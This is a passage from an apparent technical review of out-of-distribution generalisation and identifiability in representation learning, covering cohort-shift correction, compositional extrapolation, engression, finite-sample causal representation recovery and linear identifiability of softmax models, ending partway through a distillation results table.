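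These conditions do not imply the stated conclusion. Suppose the invariant part is the brightness of the light, which is unrelated to the label everywhere. Brightness satisfies all the conditions if the label frequencies are constant, but it cannot predict the label, while a raw-feature predictor that uses the object's shape may be perfect. Even when the invariant part is well chosen, a predictor with access to the raw features can compute it and make the same predictions. The best raw-feature predictor is therefore at least as good as any predictor that uses only the invariant part, so a strict advantage over raw features can hold only for particular trained predictors.

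In practice the method has no real environments to compare, so it creates artificial ones by adding different amounts of random noise to the features, and trains the invariant part to stay the same across them. A part that is insensitive to noise may still be sensitive to a change of speaker or setting, and Mai and Han acknowledge that their noise may not capture the complexity of real shifts.

On a test set of short videos with a deliberate distribution shift, the method correctly classified the sentiment of 84.4% of videos as positive or negative, compared with 82.1% for the best alternative. This is evidence for the training method, but it does not test whether the learned parts are invariant in every environment.

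### Disease evidence in known coordinates

*DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the assumptions behind its medical claim much more explicit. The claim concerns patient groups, or cohorts, that differ in makeup. Suppose a study of Alzheimer's disease enrols mostly older patients and younger healthy controls, so that age correctly indicates whether someone has the disease for 90% of participants. If age is a correct indicator for only 10% of participants in a new cohort, the error of a predictor that relies on age rises from 10% to 90%.

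Suppose disease is coded as $S=\pm1$, age as $B=\pm1$, and a test result is $D=S+B+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with standard deviation 0.5. The sign of $D-B$ gives the wrong disease state only 2.3% of the time in both cohorts. This predictor uses age to adjust the test result, but not as evidence of disease.

Zhu and colleagues generalise this to disease states that nobody observes directly. Let $z$ be the latent factors and $u$ the combination of them whose distribution within a disease state differs between cohorts. The evidence for state $s$ over a baseline state 0 in cohort $e$ is

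$$T_s(z)=\log\frac{p_e(z\mid s)}{p_e(z\mid0)}-\log\frac{p_e(u\mid s)}{p_e(u\mid0)}.$$

Subtracting the second term removes the evidence that comes from enrolment. The theorem shows that the source cohorts determine $T_s$ up to relabelling of the states, and that $T_s$ is the same in the target.

The crucial assumption is that the learner knows the latent factors in coordinates shared by all cohorts, and that in these coordinates each disease state has a normal distribution with the same covariance everywhere. The learner must also be able to match disease states across cohorts. Scanners and laboratory methods must stay the same, and the target may shift only in directions in which the source cohorts already differ.

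In simulations with three disease states, recovery of the disease state depended strongly on the coordinates. The relation between background factors and disease was reversed in the target. The table gives the AUC for recovery, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing. In the "levels" case, the disease changes the values of measurements, and in the "interactions" case it also changes how they vary together.

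| Latent factors | Enrolment correction | Levels | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True factors supplied | No | 0.043 | 0.265 |
| True factors supplied | Yes | 0.883 | 0.825 |
| Learned from the modalities | Yes | 0.118 | 0.306 |

The correction works almost as well as knowing the disease mechanism when it uses the true factors, but it fails with learned factors. The learned code still contains information about the disease state, since a classifier with access to labels could predict the disease state from it with AUCs of 0.868 and 0.832 when background and disease were unrelated. The simulated target also had different measurement sites, so the coordinates may not be the only cause of the failure.

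Better evidence about the disease does not necessarily improve predictions of a recorded outcome. Even with the true factors, the AUC for the outcome in the reversed target was 0.780 in the "levels" case, compared with 0.779 for ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues bound the excess error on the outcome by a sum that also includes differences in how cohorts record the outcome, which a better estimate of the disease state does not reduce.

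On real data, the method predicted deaths in intensive care in one American database after training on another. Its AUCs were 0.818 and 0.812 in the two directions, compared with 0.782 and 0.777 for ordinary training of the same kind of network. A different network trained with an existing robust method reached 0.820 in one direction. The two databases differ in how hospitals take and record measurements, which violates the theorem's assumptions, so these gains do not confirm the guarantee. In an exploratory test on Alzheimer's diagnosis, an earlier version of the method had an AUC of 0.711, below the 0.738 of ordinary training.

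## Predicting unseen combinations and values of factors

Zhu and colleagues' guarantee covers a new cohort only if it shifts along directions that already vary between the training cohorts. Many targets do not meet this condition. A detector whose training images show cows only on grass may be applied to a cow on snow, or a patient may receive a higher dose than anyone in the trial. The training data contain no such cases, so any prediction about them relies on an assumption about how the factors act together.

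### Five cells of nine

Suppose the average brightness of a photograph is the sum of one number for the animal and one for the background. Three animals and three backgrounds give a three-by-three grid of combinations. A learner given the brightness of the five combinations in the first row and first column can calculate the other four.

| | Grass | Sand | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 40 | 60 | 90 |
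| Camel | 50 | **70** | **100** |
| Horse | 35 | **55** | **85** |

Replacing grass with sand adds 20 to a photograph of a cow, so it must add 20 to one of a camel. For row $i$ and column $j$, the rule is

$$f(i,j)=f(i,1)+f(1,j)-f(1,1).$$

At least five cells are needed. The sum has six unknown numbers, and only one is redundant, because adding a constant to every animal's number and subtracting it from every background's number leaves each cell's total unchanged.

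The five cells must also be connected, where two cells are linked if they share a row or a column. Suppose the learner has seen cows and camels on grass and sand, and horses only on snow. Adding 30 to the number for horses and subtracting 30 from the number for snow leaves all five observations unchanged but lowers the predicted brightness of a cow on snow by 30, so the data do not determine the value of that cell.

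A single interaction between factors removes the guarantee. If combining camels with snow adds brightness, the five observed cells stay the same and the prediction of 100 can be wrong by any amount. If the learner knows the form of the interaction but not its strength, observing one more suitable cell is enough to correct the prediction.

### Additive decoders

The same reasoning applies to whole images. In an additive decoder, the mixing function is a sum of images, one for each factor:

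$$f(z)=\sum_i f_i(z_i).$$

Lachapelle and colleagues showed in 2023 that additive decoders allow Cartesian-product extrapolation, meaning the model is correct for every combination of factor values that have each occurred separately. An additive decoder can represent an image of two balls on a black background as long as neither ball hides the other.

Suppose a learned additive decoder $\hat f$ reproduces every training image, and its factors match the true ones up to invertible rescalings $\tau_i$. Then

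$$\sum_i\big[f_i(z_i)-\hat f_i(\tau_i(z_i))\big]=0$$

for every combination in the training support. If the support is an open, connected region, varying one factor at a time shows that each bracket is constant over that factor's range. The constants add up to zero, so the two decoders also agree on combinations outside the support. For example, if training images show either ball high up but never both, the model can still produce the image with both balls high. This argument takes the recovery of the factors for granted, and a learner that sees only images has to achieve that first.

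### Adding log densities

An additive decoder produces exactly one image for each combination of factor values and leaves little room for interactions between them. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, therefore assume additivity in the logarithm of the density instead. Let $z=(z_1,\dots,z_m)$ be a list of labelled attributes, such as the kind of bird and the background. In an additive energy distribution,

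$$p(x\mid z)=\frac{1}{Z(z)}\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^m E_i(x,z_i)\Big),$$

where $Z(z)$ makes the total probability 1. Each energy $E_i$ can be almost any function of the whole image and one attribute, so an attribute can influence every pixel. The model only rules out energies that depend on two attributes at once. The target may contain new combinations, but each attribute value must occur in training, and $p(x\mid z)$ must stay the same.

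One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water and land. If the training set has no waterbirds on land, the model gives

$$p(x\mid\text{waterbird, land})\ \propto\ \frac{p(x\mid\text{waterbird, water})\;p(x\mid\text{landbird, land})}{p(x\mid\text{landbird, water})}.$$

This is the calculation from the brightness table, applied to logarithms. The missing constant doesn't matter because a density must integrate to 1. For example, if the numerator contains unit-variance normal distributions centred at $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the denominator contains one centred at $(1,1)$, the formula gives the unit-variance normal distribution centred at $(-1,-1)$.

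To state the general rule, write each combination as a vector $\sigma(z)$ of zeros and ones, with a single 1 for the value of each attribute. The discrete affine hull of the training combinations $z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(k)}$ contains every combination $z$ for which some weights, possibly negative, satisfy

$$\sigma(z)=\sum_{j=1}^k\alpha_j\,\sigma(z^{(j)}),\qquad \sum_{j=1}^k\alpha_j=1.$$

Mahajan and colleagues prove that an additive energy model that matches $p(x\mid z)$ for every training combination also matches it throughout the hull.

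For two attributes, one can find the hull by sorting the observed cells into connected groups, as in the brightness table. The hull contains every combination of a row and a column from the same group. Adding any function of the image to the energies of a group's rows and subtracting it from those of its columns changes no density inside the hull but can change densities outside it. For this class of models, the observed cells therefore determine a combination's density if and only if the combination is in the hull. Outside the hull, some model that fits the observed cells perfectly is wrong, though a particular trained network could still happen to be right.

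Five attributes with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, and the hull of 46 well-chosen ones contains all the others. If combinations are drawn at random, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that their hull contains all the others after about 3,300 draws. That figure is pessimistic, since the same proof shows that the average number of draws needed is at most about 166.

### From densities to a classifier

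Estimating the density of whole images is impractical, so Mahajan and colleagues train a classifier in two steps, a method they call compositional risk minimisation (CRM).

1. Train the classifier to predict all attributes jointly. The score of a combination is the sum of one learned score per attribute value, the logarithm of the combination's frequency in training, and a learned bias.
2. Replace the training frequencies with those expected in the target, or with equal ones if nothing is known, and compute a new bias for every combination.

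The bias stands for $\log Z(z)$, which the first step cannot learn for a missing combination. The second step estimates it by an average over the training images. With exact energies this relies on the identity

$$Z(z)=\mathbb E_S\left[\frac{\exp\big(-\sum_iE_i(x,z_i)\big)}{p_S(x)}\right],$$

which is importance weighting from the training images to the unseen group. The average can therefore be as unreliable as any other reweighted estimate in high dimension.

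The theorem guarantees that the resulting classifier is the best possible on the target if the target combinations lie in the hull, their frequencies are known, and the first classifier gives exact probabilities for every possible image. In the normal example, suppose the centres are at $\pm5$ instead of $\pm1$. The missing group is then ten standard deviations from the nearest training groups, and only about three in ten million examples from either of them lie even halfway to it. The support condition still holds, but no sample of realistic size is enough to determine the probabilities near the missing group.

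Mahajan and colleagues removed one group at a time from the training and validation data of five datasets and kept it in the test data. A sixth dataset, NICO++, already lacked 23 of its 360 groups in training. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over the choice of missing group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method | CRM without the new bias | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 77.3% | 55.7% | 78.7% |
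| CelebA (hair colour) | 39.0% | 67.8% | 58.9% | 81.8% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 60.5% | 68.2% | 58.7% | 73.4% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 7.5% | 55.0% | 30.4% | 58.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.9% | 65.7% | 52.4% | 67.9% |
| NICO++ (60 classes, 6 settings) | 35.3% | 36.7% | 31.0% | 40.3% |

The new bias is clearly necessary. The lead over the best other method is large on CelebA but small on Waterbirds, where the paper's tables give scores for the runner-up that differ by two points. On NICO++ the lead is smaller than the standard error. When no group was missing, CRM reached 89.0% on CelebA and 74.7% on MultiNLI. A missing group therefore lowers accuracy by 7 points on CelebA and 16 on MultiNLI, although the theorem predicts no loss with unlimited data. Either the energies are not quite additive or there is too little data, and the experiments do not show which. In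 the five datasets with a deliberately removed group, that group always lay inside the hull, so the results do not test what happens outside it.

### When agreement extends to a new condition

Mahajan and colleagues work with labelled attributes that act directly on the image. The concept modulation models of Yi and colleagues put latent factors in between. An attribute $a$, such as a drug or an environment, determines the distribution of the latent factors $c$, and one mixing process, the same under all conditions, turns $c$ into the observation. The effect of an attribute is its attribute potential,

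$$\Delta_a(c)=\log p(c\mid a)-\log p(c\mid a_0),$$

where $a_0$ is a reference condition. In this notation, their criterion for extrapolation is that $\Delta'_a(c)=\Delta_a(\tau(c))$ holds for the unseen condition as well as the observed ones, where $\tau$ is the transformation of the latent space that relates the two models.

Predicting an unseen condition requires an assumption that links it to the observed ones. If each attribute can have any effect, the effect of an unseen drug can change without altering the data on the others. Yi and colleagues give a sufficient assumption: each attribute has a fixed vector description $\varphi(a)$, and every potential in the model class is linear in $\varphi(a)$, apart from a constant that does not depend on $c$. Agreement on the observed attributes then extends to every attribute whose description is a weighted sum of observed descriptions with weights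 that add up to 1. If the description is the zero-one vector $\sigma(z)$, this is the hull condition again.

The description can also include interactions. Suppose each condition is a set of drugs, and the drugs interact only in pairs. Up to a constant, the potential of three drugs together is

$$\Delta_{123}=\Delta_{12}+\Delta_{13}+\Delta_{23}-\Delta_1-\Delta_2-\Delta_3.$$

For 20 drugs, data on untreated patients, each single drug and each of the 190 pairs determine the outcome distribution for all 1,048,576 possible sets, provided that no three or more drugs interact. The interaction between camels and snow was harmful because the training data did not contain that pair. Similarly, these 211 conditions would not reveal a three-way interaction, because none of them combines three drugs.

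A similar sum applies to causal interventions. If one experiment changes the mechanism of one factor and another changes that of a different factor, the potentials add, and the two experiments determine what happens when both interventions are made together. The framework also recovers earlier identifiability results for non-linear ICA with auxiliary variables, causal representation learning and perturbation modelling. These results share the step from matching data to a transformation $\tau$, which the framework supplies. The arguments that restrict $\tau$, for example to reordering and rescaling, still come from the original papers.

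The theorems require every condition to give positive density to the same latent values. An intervention can satisfy this by drawing a factor at random from its full range, but not by setting it to a fixed value.

### Stronger interventions

The simplest way to predict the effect of a higher dose is to assume that the effect is linear. In a 2025 perturbation model by von Kügelgen and colleagues, which Yi and colleagues use as an example, the latent state is normal with fixed variance and a mean that moves in proportion to the dose. Observations at doses 0 and 1 then determine the distribution at dose 3:

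$$p(x\mid3)\ \propto\ \frac{p(x\mid1)^3}{p(x\mid0)^2}.$$

The formula holds for any invertible mixing function and does not require the learner to recover the latent state. But if each unit of dose moves the state by two standard deviations, only about one in 30,000 measurements at dose 1 is as far out as the centre of the distribution at dose 3. Cubing the estimated densities in that region turns small errors into large ones.

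If a drug's effect levels off after dose 1, the formula is wrong, and data from doses 0 and 1 can't show this. Data from a third dose could, but only if the effect starts to level off below that dose.

Saengkyongam and colleagues use linear intervention effects to predict an outcome that depends on the latent state. According to Yi and colleagues, they identify the state up to an affine map and derive predictions for intervention values outside the training support. Identification up to an affine map is enough to extrapolate the mean state, because a mean that is linear in the intervention value stays linear under such a map. But the outcome can be a non-linear function of the state, so predicting it also requires knowing that function at the states the new intervention value produces. Some training cases may already have reached those states through random variation.

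### Noise before and after the nonlinearity

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, build a method on such variation. Suppose doctors prescribe doses $x$ between 2 and 10, patients absorb $x+\eta$, and the response is

$$y=g(x+\eta).$$

Some patients prescribed a dose of 10 absorb 11 or 12, so their responses carry information about $g$ beyond 10. If the noise is instead measurement error in the response, then $y=g(x)+\eta$, and every observation depends on $g$ only at doses of 10 or below.

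The learner doesn't observe the absorbed dose but can recover it from the distribution of responses. Let $g(u)=u^2$, and let the noise be uniform between $-2$ and $2$. The learner knows only that $g$ is increasing and that the noise has median 0.

1. The median response at dose $x$ is $g(x)$, so the medians give $g$ up to 10.
2. At dose 8, 90% of responses are below 92.16. This is also the median response at dose 9.6, so the 90% quantile of the noise is 1.6.
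3. At dose 10, 90% of responses are below 134.56, so $g(11.6)=134.56$.

Higher quantiles extend the curve to 12. A method that estimates only the mean or median response discards this information, so engression fits the whole distribution. A network turns the input and a random number $\varepsilon$ into a simulated response $\hat g(x,\varepsilon)$, and training minimises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\,|y-\hat g(x,\varepsilon)|-\tfrac12\,|\hat g(x,\varepsilon)-\hat g(x,\varepsilon')|\,\Big],$$

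where $\varepsilon'$ is a second random number. The first term draws the simulated responses towards the real ones, and the second rewards them for differing from each other. Only the true distribution of responses at each input minimises the sum.

Shen and Meinshausen prove that when noise is added before the nonlinearity $g$, the responses in the training range determine the distribution of responses at every input, provided that $g$ is strictly monotone and twice differentiable and the noise is unbounded in both directions. If the noise is added after $g$ instead, the same assumptions put no limit on the error outside the training range. Extrapolation then works only if any two functions in the class that agree on the training range also agree outside it, as linear functions do.

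Bounded noise limits how far one can extrapolate. If $|\eta| \le \eta_{\max}$, engression recovers a non-linear $g$ up to $x_{\max}+\eta_{\max}$, which is 12 in the example. It can therefore predict the median response up to a dose of 12, but the 90% quantile only up to 10.4, because that quantile depends on the value of $g$ at 1.6 above the dose. The mean becomes uncertain once the dose exceeds 10, but the uncertainty grows slowly. If the slope of $g$ is at most $L$, two engression solutions that fit the training distribution perfectly differ by at most $L/8$ in their mean at dose 11, whereas two least-squares solutions can differ by $L$.

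These results assume unlimited data. A finite-sample theorem covers the case where $g$ is quadratic and the training inputs take only two values. Ordinary regression then has infinitely many solutions, because a quadratic has three coefficients. Engression estimates the correct coefficients with an error of order $n^{-1/3}$. If the noise comes after the nonlinearity, engression instead converges to the straight line through the two mean responses. This is because the spread of responses is then the same at both inputs, and noise before the nonlinearity can produce equal spread only if $g$ is linear.

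In the engression model, noise enters before the nonlinearity, so the quantile curves are horizontal shifts of one another. The model can be rejected if the data lack this pattern, but finding the pattern does not confirm it. A model whose noise enters after the nonlinearity and may depend on $x$ in any way can fit the same data up to dose 10 and continue arbitrarily beyond it.

Shen and Meinshausen illustrate engression with air-quality data, predicting one pollutant from another after training on the lowest quarter of the input values. Engression and least squares performed about equally well inside that range. Beyond it, engression stayed accurate for some distance, while predictions from repeated least-squares fits of the same networks varied widely. Most of the theory covers a single input. The distance over which extrapolation works depends on the noise, and when there is little noise,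 the data give almost no information about the relation outside their range.

### From single drugs to combinations

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, apply the idea to data in which only one input is active at a time, such as patients who each take a single drug. This corresponds to seeing only the first row and column of the brightness table, but with an interaction to predict. Their model is

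$$y=\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_k g_k\big(\beta_k\cdot x+h_k(\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise. The functions $f_j$ describe separate effects, and each non-linear $g_k$ combines at least two inputs.

A simple case is $y=\exp(x_1+x_2+\varepsilon)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the doses of two drugs and $\varepsilon$ is noise with median zero. The median response is 1 without treatment and 2.72 after one unit of either drug. Adding the separate effects predicts 4.44 for both drugs together, but the median is actually 7.39. Data from patients on one drug can be used to estimate the exponential curve, because the noise gives some of them values of $x_1+x_2+\varepsilon$ in the range typical of the combination.

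However, the noise gives information only about the curve and doesn't test the assumption that doses add up inside it. The formula $y=\exp(x_1+x_2-x_1x_2+\varepsilon)$ gives exactly the same data for single drugs, so no single-drug experiment can rule it out, yet its median for the combination is 2.72.

Šola and colleagues show that, within their model class, single-input data determine the response distribution for all combinations of the observed values. Their result assumes, among other things, that the interaction part is strictly monotone in the noise and that no two interaction terms involve the same set of inputs. The neural networks that implement the method do not enforce all of these assumptions. Šola and colleagues report successful predictions for drug combinations and for the joint settings of machine-learning models. They usually use one interaction term and note that it is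 hard to tell from single-input data whether this is the right number, so checking it requires some data on combinations.

### Photographs with captions

Captions could in principle provide the conditions that these theorems need. Yi and colleagues mention them as a possible form of supervision for future work but prove nothing about them. If each caption were a set of words from a list of 20, and the words affected the image only individually or in pairs, photographs for 211 captions would determine the distribution of images for every other caption.

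Real captions do not fit this model. "A dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" contain the same words, so the model would need separate attributes for the chaser and the chased. Captions also leave things out, and if they never mention the weather, a change in weather in the target changes the distribution of images for a given caption.

The support assumption is a more basic problem. A clear photograph shows unambiguously whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird and whether the background is land or water, so its density is zero in every group but its own. For a photograph of a waterbird on land, the product formula becomes zero times zero divided by zero. Mahajan and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem by assuming that every image is possible in every group, and Yi and colleagues make the corresponding assumption about latent factors.

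It is also hard to show that a combination is new to a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. Mahajan and colleagues removed whole groups from their datasets, but they started from pretrained networks, whose training data may already have included removed combinations such as waterbirds on land.

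## From exact identifiability to finite data and trained networks

Most theorems about recovering latent factors assume unlimited data, a perfect fit and a model class that contains the true model. A trained network meets none of these conditions exactly, and researchers have begun to relax them, mostly one at a time.

### A finite sample and few environments

The strongest finite-sample result concerns linear mixing. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, study the model

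$$x=Bz,\qquad z=A^\top z+\nu.$$

The matrix $B$ turns $d$ latent factors into $p$ observed values, $A$ contains the direct causal effects between factors, and the noise terms in $\nu$ are independent. An intervention holds factors constant. Each environment can hold many factors constant at once, and the learner is not given their identities. For any two factors, one environment must hold the first constant but not the second, and another must do the reverse.

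For example, suppose there are six factors and four environments, and each factor is off in a different pair of environments. Three factors are then active in each environment, so the observations there fill a three-dimensional space. If the first factor is off in environments 1 and 2, it is the only factor active in both environments 3 and 4. The spaces for environments 3 and 4 therefore share a single direction, which is the first factor's column of $B$. The other columns can be found in the same way, up to order and scale.

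The dimension of the space that several environments share equals the number of factors active in all of them. From these counts, the learner can work out which factors each intervention switched off. To find the causal graph, the learner also needs intervention-free data at two noise levels, and the ratio between the two noise variances must differ from factor to factor.

Nine interventions can separate up to 126 factors, because there are 126 ways to choose four of the nine. The number of interventions required for $d$ factors grows like $\log d$, and no method can improve on this rate, even when the factors are observed directly and the intervention targets are known. If each intervention targets only one factor, the number must grow in proportion to $d$.

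For $n$ observations in total and at most $r$ active factors per environment, Lee and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-1/(pn)$,

$$\frac1{\sqrt d}\,\min_D\|\widehat B-BD\|_F\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{r\log(pn)}{n}},$$

where $D$ ranges over rescalings of the columns. The estimated causal graph is exactly right if every non-zero effect is at least of the order of $d\sqrt{\log(pn)/n}$.

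With all constants set to 1, the error in $B$ is about 0.04 for 100 factors, nine interventions that each leave 56 factors active, images with 27,648 values and a million observations. Ten times as many pixels would barely change the error, because it depends on $p$ only logarithmically. But in this example, the theorem guarantees recovery of the causal graph only if all effects are larger than about 0.5. It also requires the smallest eigenvalue of $B^\top B$ to be at least half the largest, so the factors must affect the image with similar strength and in clearly different directions.

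The error falls faster than in an earlier result by Acartürk and colleagues for single-factor interventions, where it falls like $n^{-1/4}$. Halving the error now takes four times the data instead of sixteen.

The method requires noise-free measurements. Independent noise in every pixel would give each covariance matrix full rank, so the rank would no longer show how many factors are active. The method would also fail to detect an intervention that changes a factor's distribution without holding the factor constant, because the rank would stay the same. Lee and colleagues mention experiments that disable several genes at once as an application, but measurements of gene activity are noisy, and disabling a gene may not remove all variation in a latent factor.

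### When a small error in the assumptions matters

Some identifiability theorems fail if their assumptions are wrong by an amount that no dataset could reveal. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, by Buchholz and Schölkopf, illustrates this with analytic and smooth functions. The values of an analytic function on a tiny interval determine it everywhere, but two smooth functions can agree on that interval and differ elsewhere. A proof that uses analyticity may therefore be invalid for smooth functions. Both classes can fit any finite dataset equally well, so the data cannot show which assumption is right.

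The same problem arises whenever a theorem shows that the mixing function is identifiable within a class that can approximate every continuous invertible function. For any finite sample, the class then contains functions too close to a false solution to be distinguished from it. Piecewise linear functions, for example, are identifiable up to a linear map when the factors are normally distributed, yet they can approximate any continuous function.

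Buchholz and Schölkopf illustrate this with two Gaussian factors. Rotating each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged. They used a piecewise linear approximation of this map as the true mixing function and started a variational autoencoder at the correct solution, but training moved it to a simple rotation or reflection of the data. The correct solution was identifiable in theory, but the difference in fit was too small to outweigh the network's bias towards simple functions.

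A more robust result holds for mixing functions that nearly preserve small distances. A function that preserves them exactly is a local isometry, and its Jacobian at every point is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Let $\Theta(f)$ measure how far the Jacobian of $f$ and its inverse are from rotations, averaged over the factor space. A theorem from elasticity theory shows that if the Jacobian of a map between spaces of equal dimension is close to some rotation at every point, the whole map is close to a single rotation plus a shift. This is surprising because the assumption allows a different rotation at each point.

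Among all models that generate the observed distribution, the learner chooses the one closest to an isometry and then applies linear ICA. The average correlation between the true factors and the recovered ones is at least

$$1-C\,\Theta(f)^2,$$

so halving the deviation from an isometry reduces the guaranteed loss of correlation by a factor of four. The theorem requires independent non-Gaussian factors on a bounded, connected region, with a density that is bounded above and away from zero. It would not cover a collection of images that falls into separate clusters with nothing in between.

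High dimension may help here, since Buchholz and Schölkopf construct random mixing functions that come closer to isometries as the number of observed values grows. But the constant $C$ is unknown, the guarantee applies only to the most isometric solution, and finding that solution is a hard optimisation problem. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the distribution of the observations exactly.

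*Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) considers the effect of wrongly assuming that parts of an observation are independent. In its example, a chest X-ray depends on whether the patient has lung cancer and on how deeply the patient breathes in. Earlier theorems divide the image into three blocks and require the blocks to be independent once the latent disease state is fixed. Breathing affects all three blocks, so they remain dependent.

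If the blocks were independent, one could compute from the data a matrix with one eigenvalue for each latent state, equal to the probability of a given observation in the second block under that state. If a region is dark in 80% of patients with the disease and 30% of those without it, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.3. A disturbance of size $P$ moves each eigenvalue by at most $\kappa P$, where $\kappa\ge1$ measures how sensitive the matrix is. For $\kappa=2$, the two values remain distinguishable if $P$ is below 0.125.

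Li and colleagues claim that the latent variables can be recovered exactly, up to an invertible transformation, below a threshold of this kind. Otherwise, they bound the error by $(\kappa P+\hat\kappa\hat P)/c$. The symbols with hats refer to the learned model, and $c$ measures how strongly the latent variables affect the second block.

The exact claim seems to apply only to a finite number of latent states. It requires the disturbance to be below a threshold proportional to the smallest gap between eigenvalues. But the theorem treats the latent variables as continuous, which normally puts infinitely many eigenvalues within a bounded range, so the smallest gap is zero and no disturbance is small enough. The approximate bound does not need a gap, but the size of the disturbance depends on how the observations are distributed given the unobserved factors.

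### Linear identifiability of softmax models

For trained networks, one can ask a more modest question than whether they recover the true factors: do two networks that make the same predictions also represent their inputs in the same way? For the last layer of many networks, the answer is yes, up to a linear map. These networks compute the probability of a label $y$ by a softmax,

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

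Here $f(x)$ is the network's last representation of the input $x$, a list of $m$ numbers, and $g(y)$ is a vector for the label $y$. In a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token, a word or part of a word. The family also includes image classifiers and models such as BERT, which predict hidden words in a sentence.

Roeder and colleagues proved the theorem in 2021 under a diversity condition. The representations $f(x)$ must span all $m$ dimensions, and so must the differences $\tilde g(y)=g(y)-g(y_0)$ between the label vectors and that of some fixed label $y_0$. If a second model $(f',g')$ then gives the same probabilities, there is an invertible matrix $A$ with

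$$f(x)=A\,f'(x)\quad\text{for all } x.$$

For the proof, divide the probability of $y$ by that of $y_0$ and take the logarithm. The denominator of the softmax cancels, which leaves $f(x)\cdot\tilde g(y)$. Since the two models give the same probabilities,

$$f(x)\cdot\tilde g(y)=f'(x)\cdot\tilde g'(y)$$

for every input and label. Choose $m$ labels whose vectors $\tilde g(y)$ are linearly independent and put these vectors into the columns of a matrix $L$, and those of the second model into $L'$. The equations become $L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x)$, so $f(x)=L^{-\top}L'^\top f'(x)$. This gives $A=L^{-\top}L'^\top$. It is invertible because the vectors $f(x)$ span all $m$ dimensions.

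The condition requires more labels than dimensions. Language models usually meet it. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and representations with about a thousand dimensions. A classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional last layer has too few labels to meet it.

### Similar predictions from different representations

Separately trained networks never make exactly the same predictions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether the theorem still holds approximately when the predictions are close. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' label probabilities, averaged over inputs. This is a natural choice because training with the cross-entropy loss minimises the same divergence between the data and the model.

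The divergence between two models' predicted distributions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their representations. The proof constructs two such models. In the first, all label vectors have the same length $\rho$, and each input's representation points towards the vector of its correct label. The second swaps some of the label vectors and moves the representations with them. As $\rho$ grows, both models become certain of the same correct answers, so the divergence goes to zero. The representations do not change with $\rho$, so they remain equally different.

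In a two-dimensional example, six labels lie at equal angles around a circle, $\rho=18$, and an input's representation has length 1 and points at "cat". In the first model, "dog" is the next label, 60 degrees away. Its logit, the number that enters the softmax, is $18\cos60^\circ=9$, compared with 18 for "cat", so its probability is about 0.0001. In the second model, "dog" has swapped places with the label after it, so its logit is $-9$ and its probability is about $10^{-12}$. The change adds only about 0.002 to the divergence because both models give "dog" a probability close to zero.

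In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues increased $\rho$ from 3 to 18, and the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. This measure is 1 if a linear map relates two representations and 0 if they have no linear relation.

They found a similar pattern in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Two networks with two-dimensional representations had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. In one, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other, between cars and horses. However, the divergence between these networks was about 1.1, so their predictions were not nearly identical, and the example shows only that networks with similar test loss can learn different representations. Two dimensions is also unusually few, and in experiments on artificial data, wider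 networks learned more similar representations.

### Logits control similarity

In the example of the six labels, the probabilities hardly change but the logit of "dog" changes by 18. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore compare the logits directly. Let $u(x)$ be the list of a model's logits for all labels, shifted so that they add up to zero, and define

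$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2=\mathbb E\,\|u(x)-u'(x)\|^2.$$

Then the mean canonical correlation between $f$ and $f'$ is at least

$$1-\frac{d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of the first model's logits in the weakest of the $m$ directions in which they vary. For $m=50$, $\mu=4$ and a squared logit distance of 10, this gives 0.95.

The bound follows from a regression argument. The second model's logits are linear in $f'(x)$ and predict the first model's logits with a mean squared error of at most $d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2$. Each canonical correlation $\rho_i$ contributes at least $(1-\rho_i^2)\mu$ to the error of any linear prediction from $f'(x)$. Summing the $m$ contributions and using $1-\rho_i\le1-\rho_i^2$ gives the bound.

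A small divergence does limit the logit distance if both models give every label a probability of at least $\tau$:

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, and in a real language model it is far smaller. Even at $\tau = 1/50{,}000$, a divergence of 0.001 guarantees only that the squared logit distance is at most about 23,000. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on $\tau$ cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

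The choice of distance matters in distillation, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher, usually by minimising the divergence between their probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues compared this method with matching the logits, using either absolute or squared differences, on synthetic images of birds from 33 classes. Each bird also had one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. The teacher learned both classes and attributes, while the students learned only from the teacher's class predictions. The researchers then used a linear classifier to predict the attribute from each network's representation.

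| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student, divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
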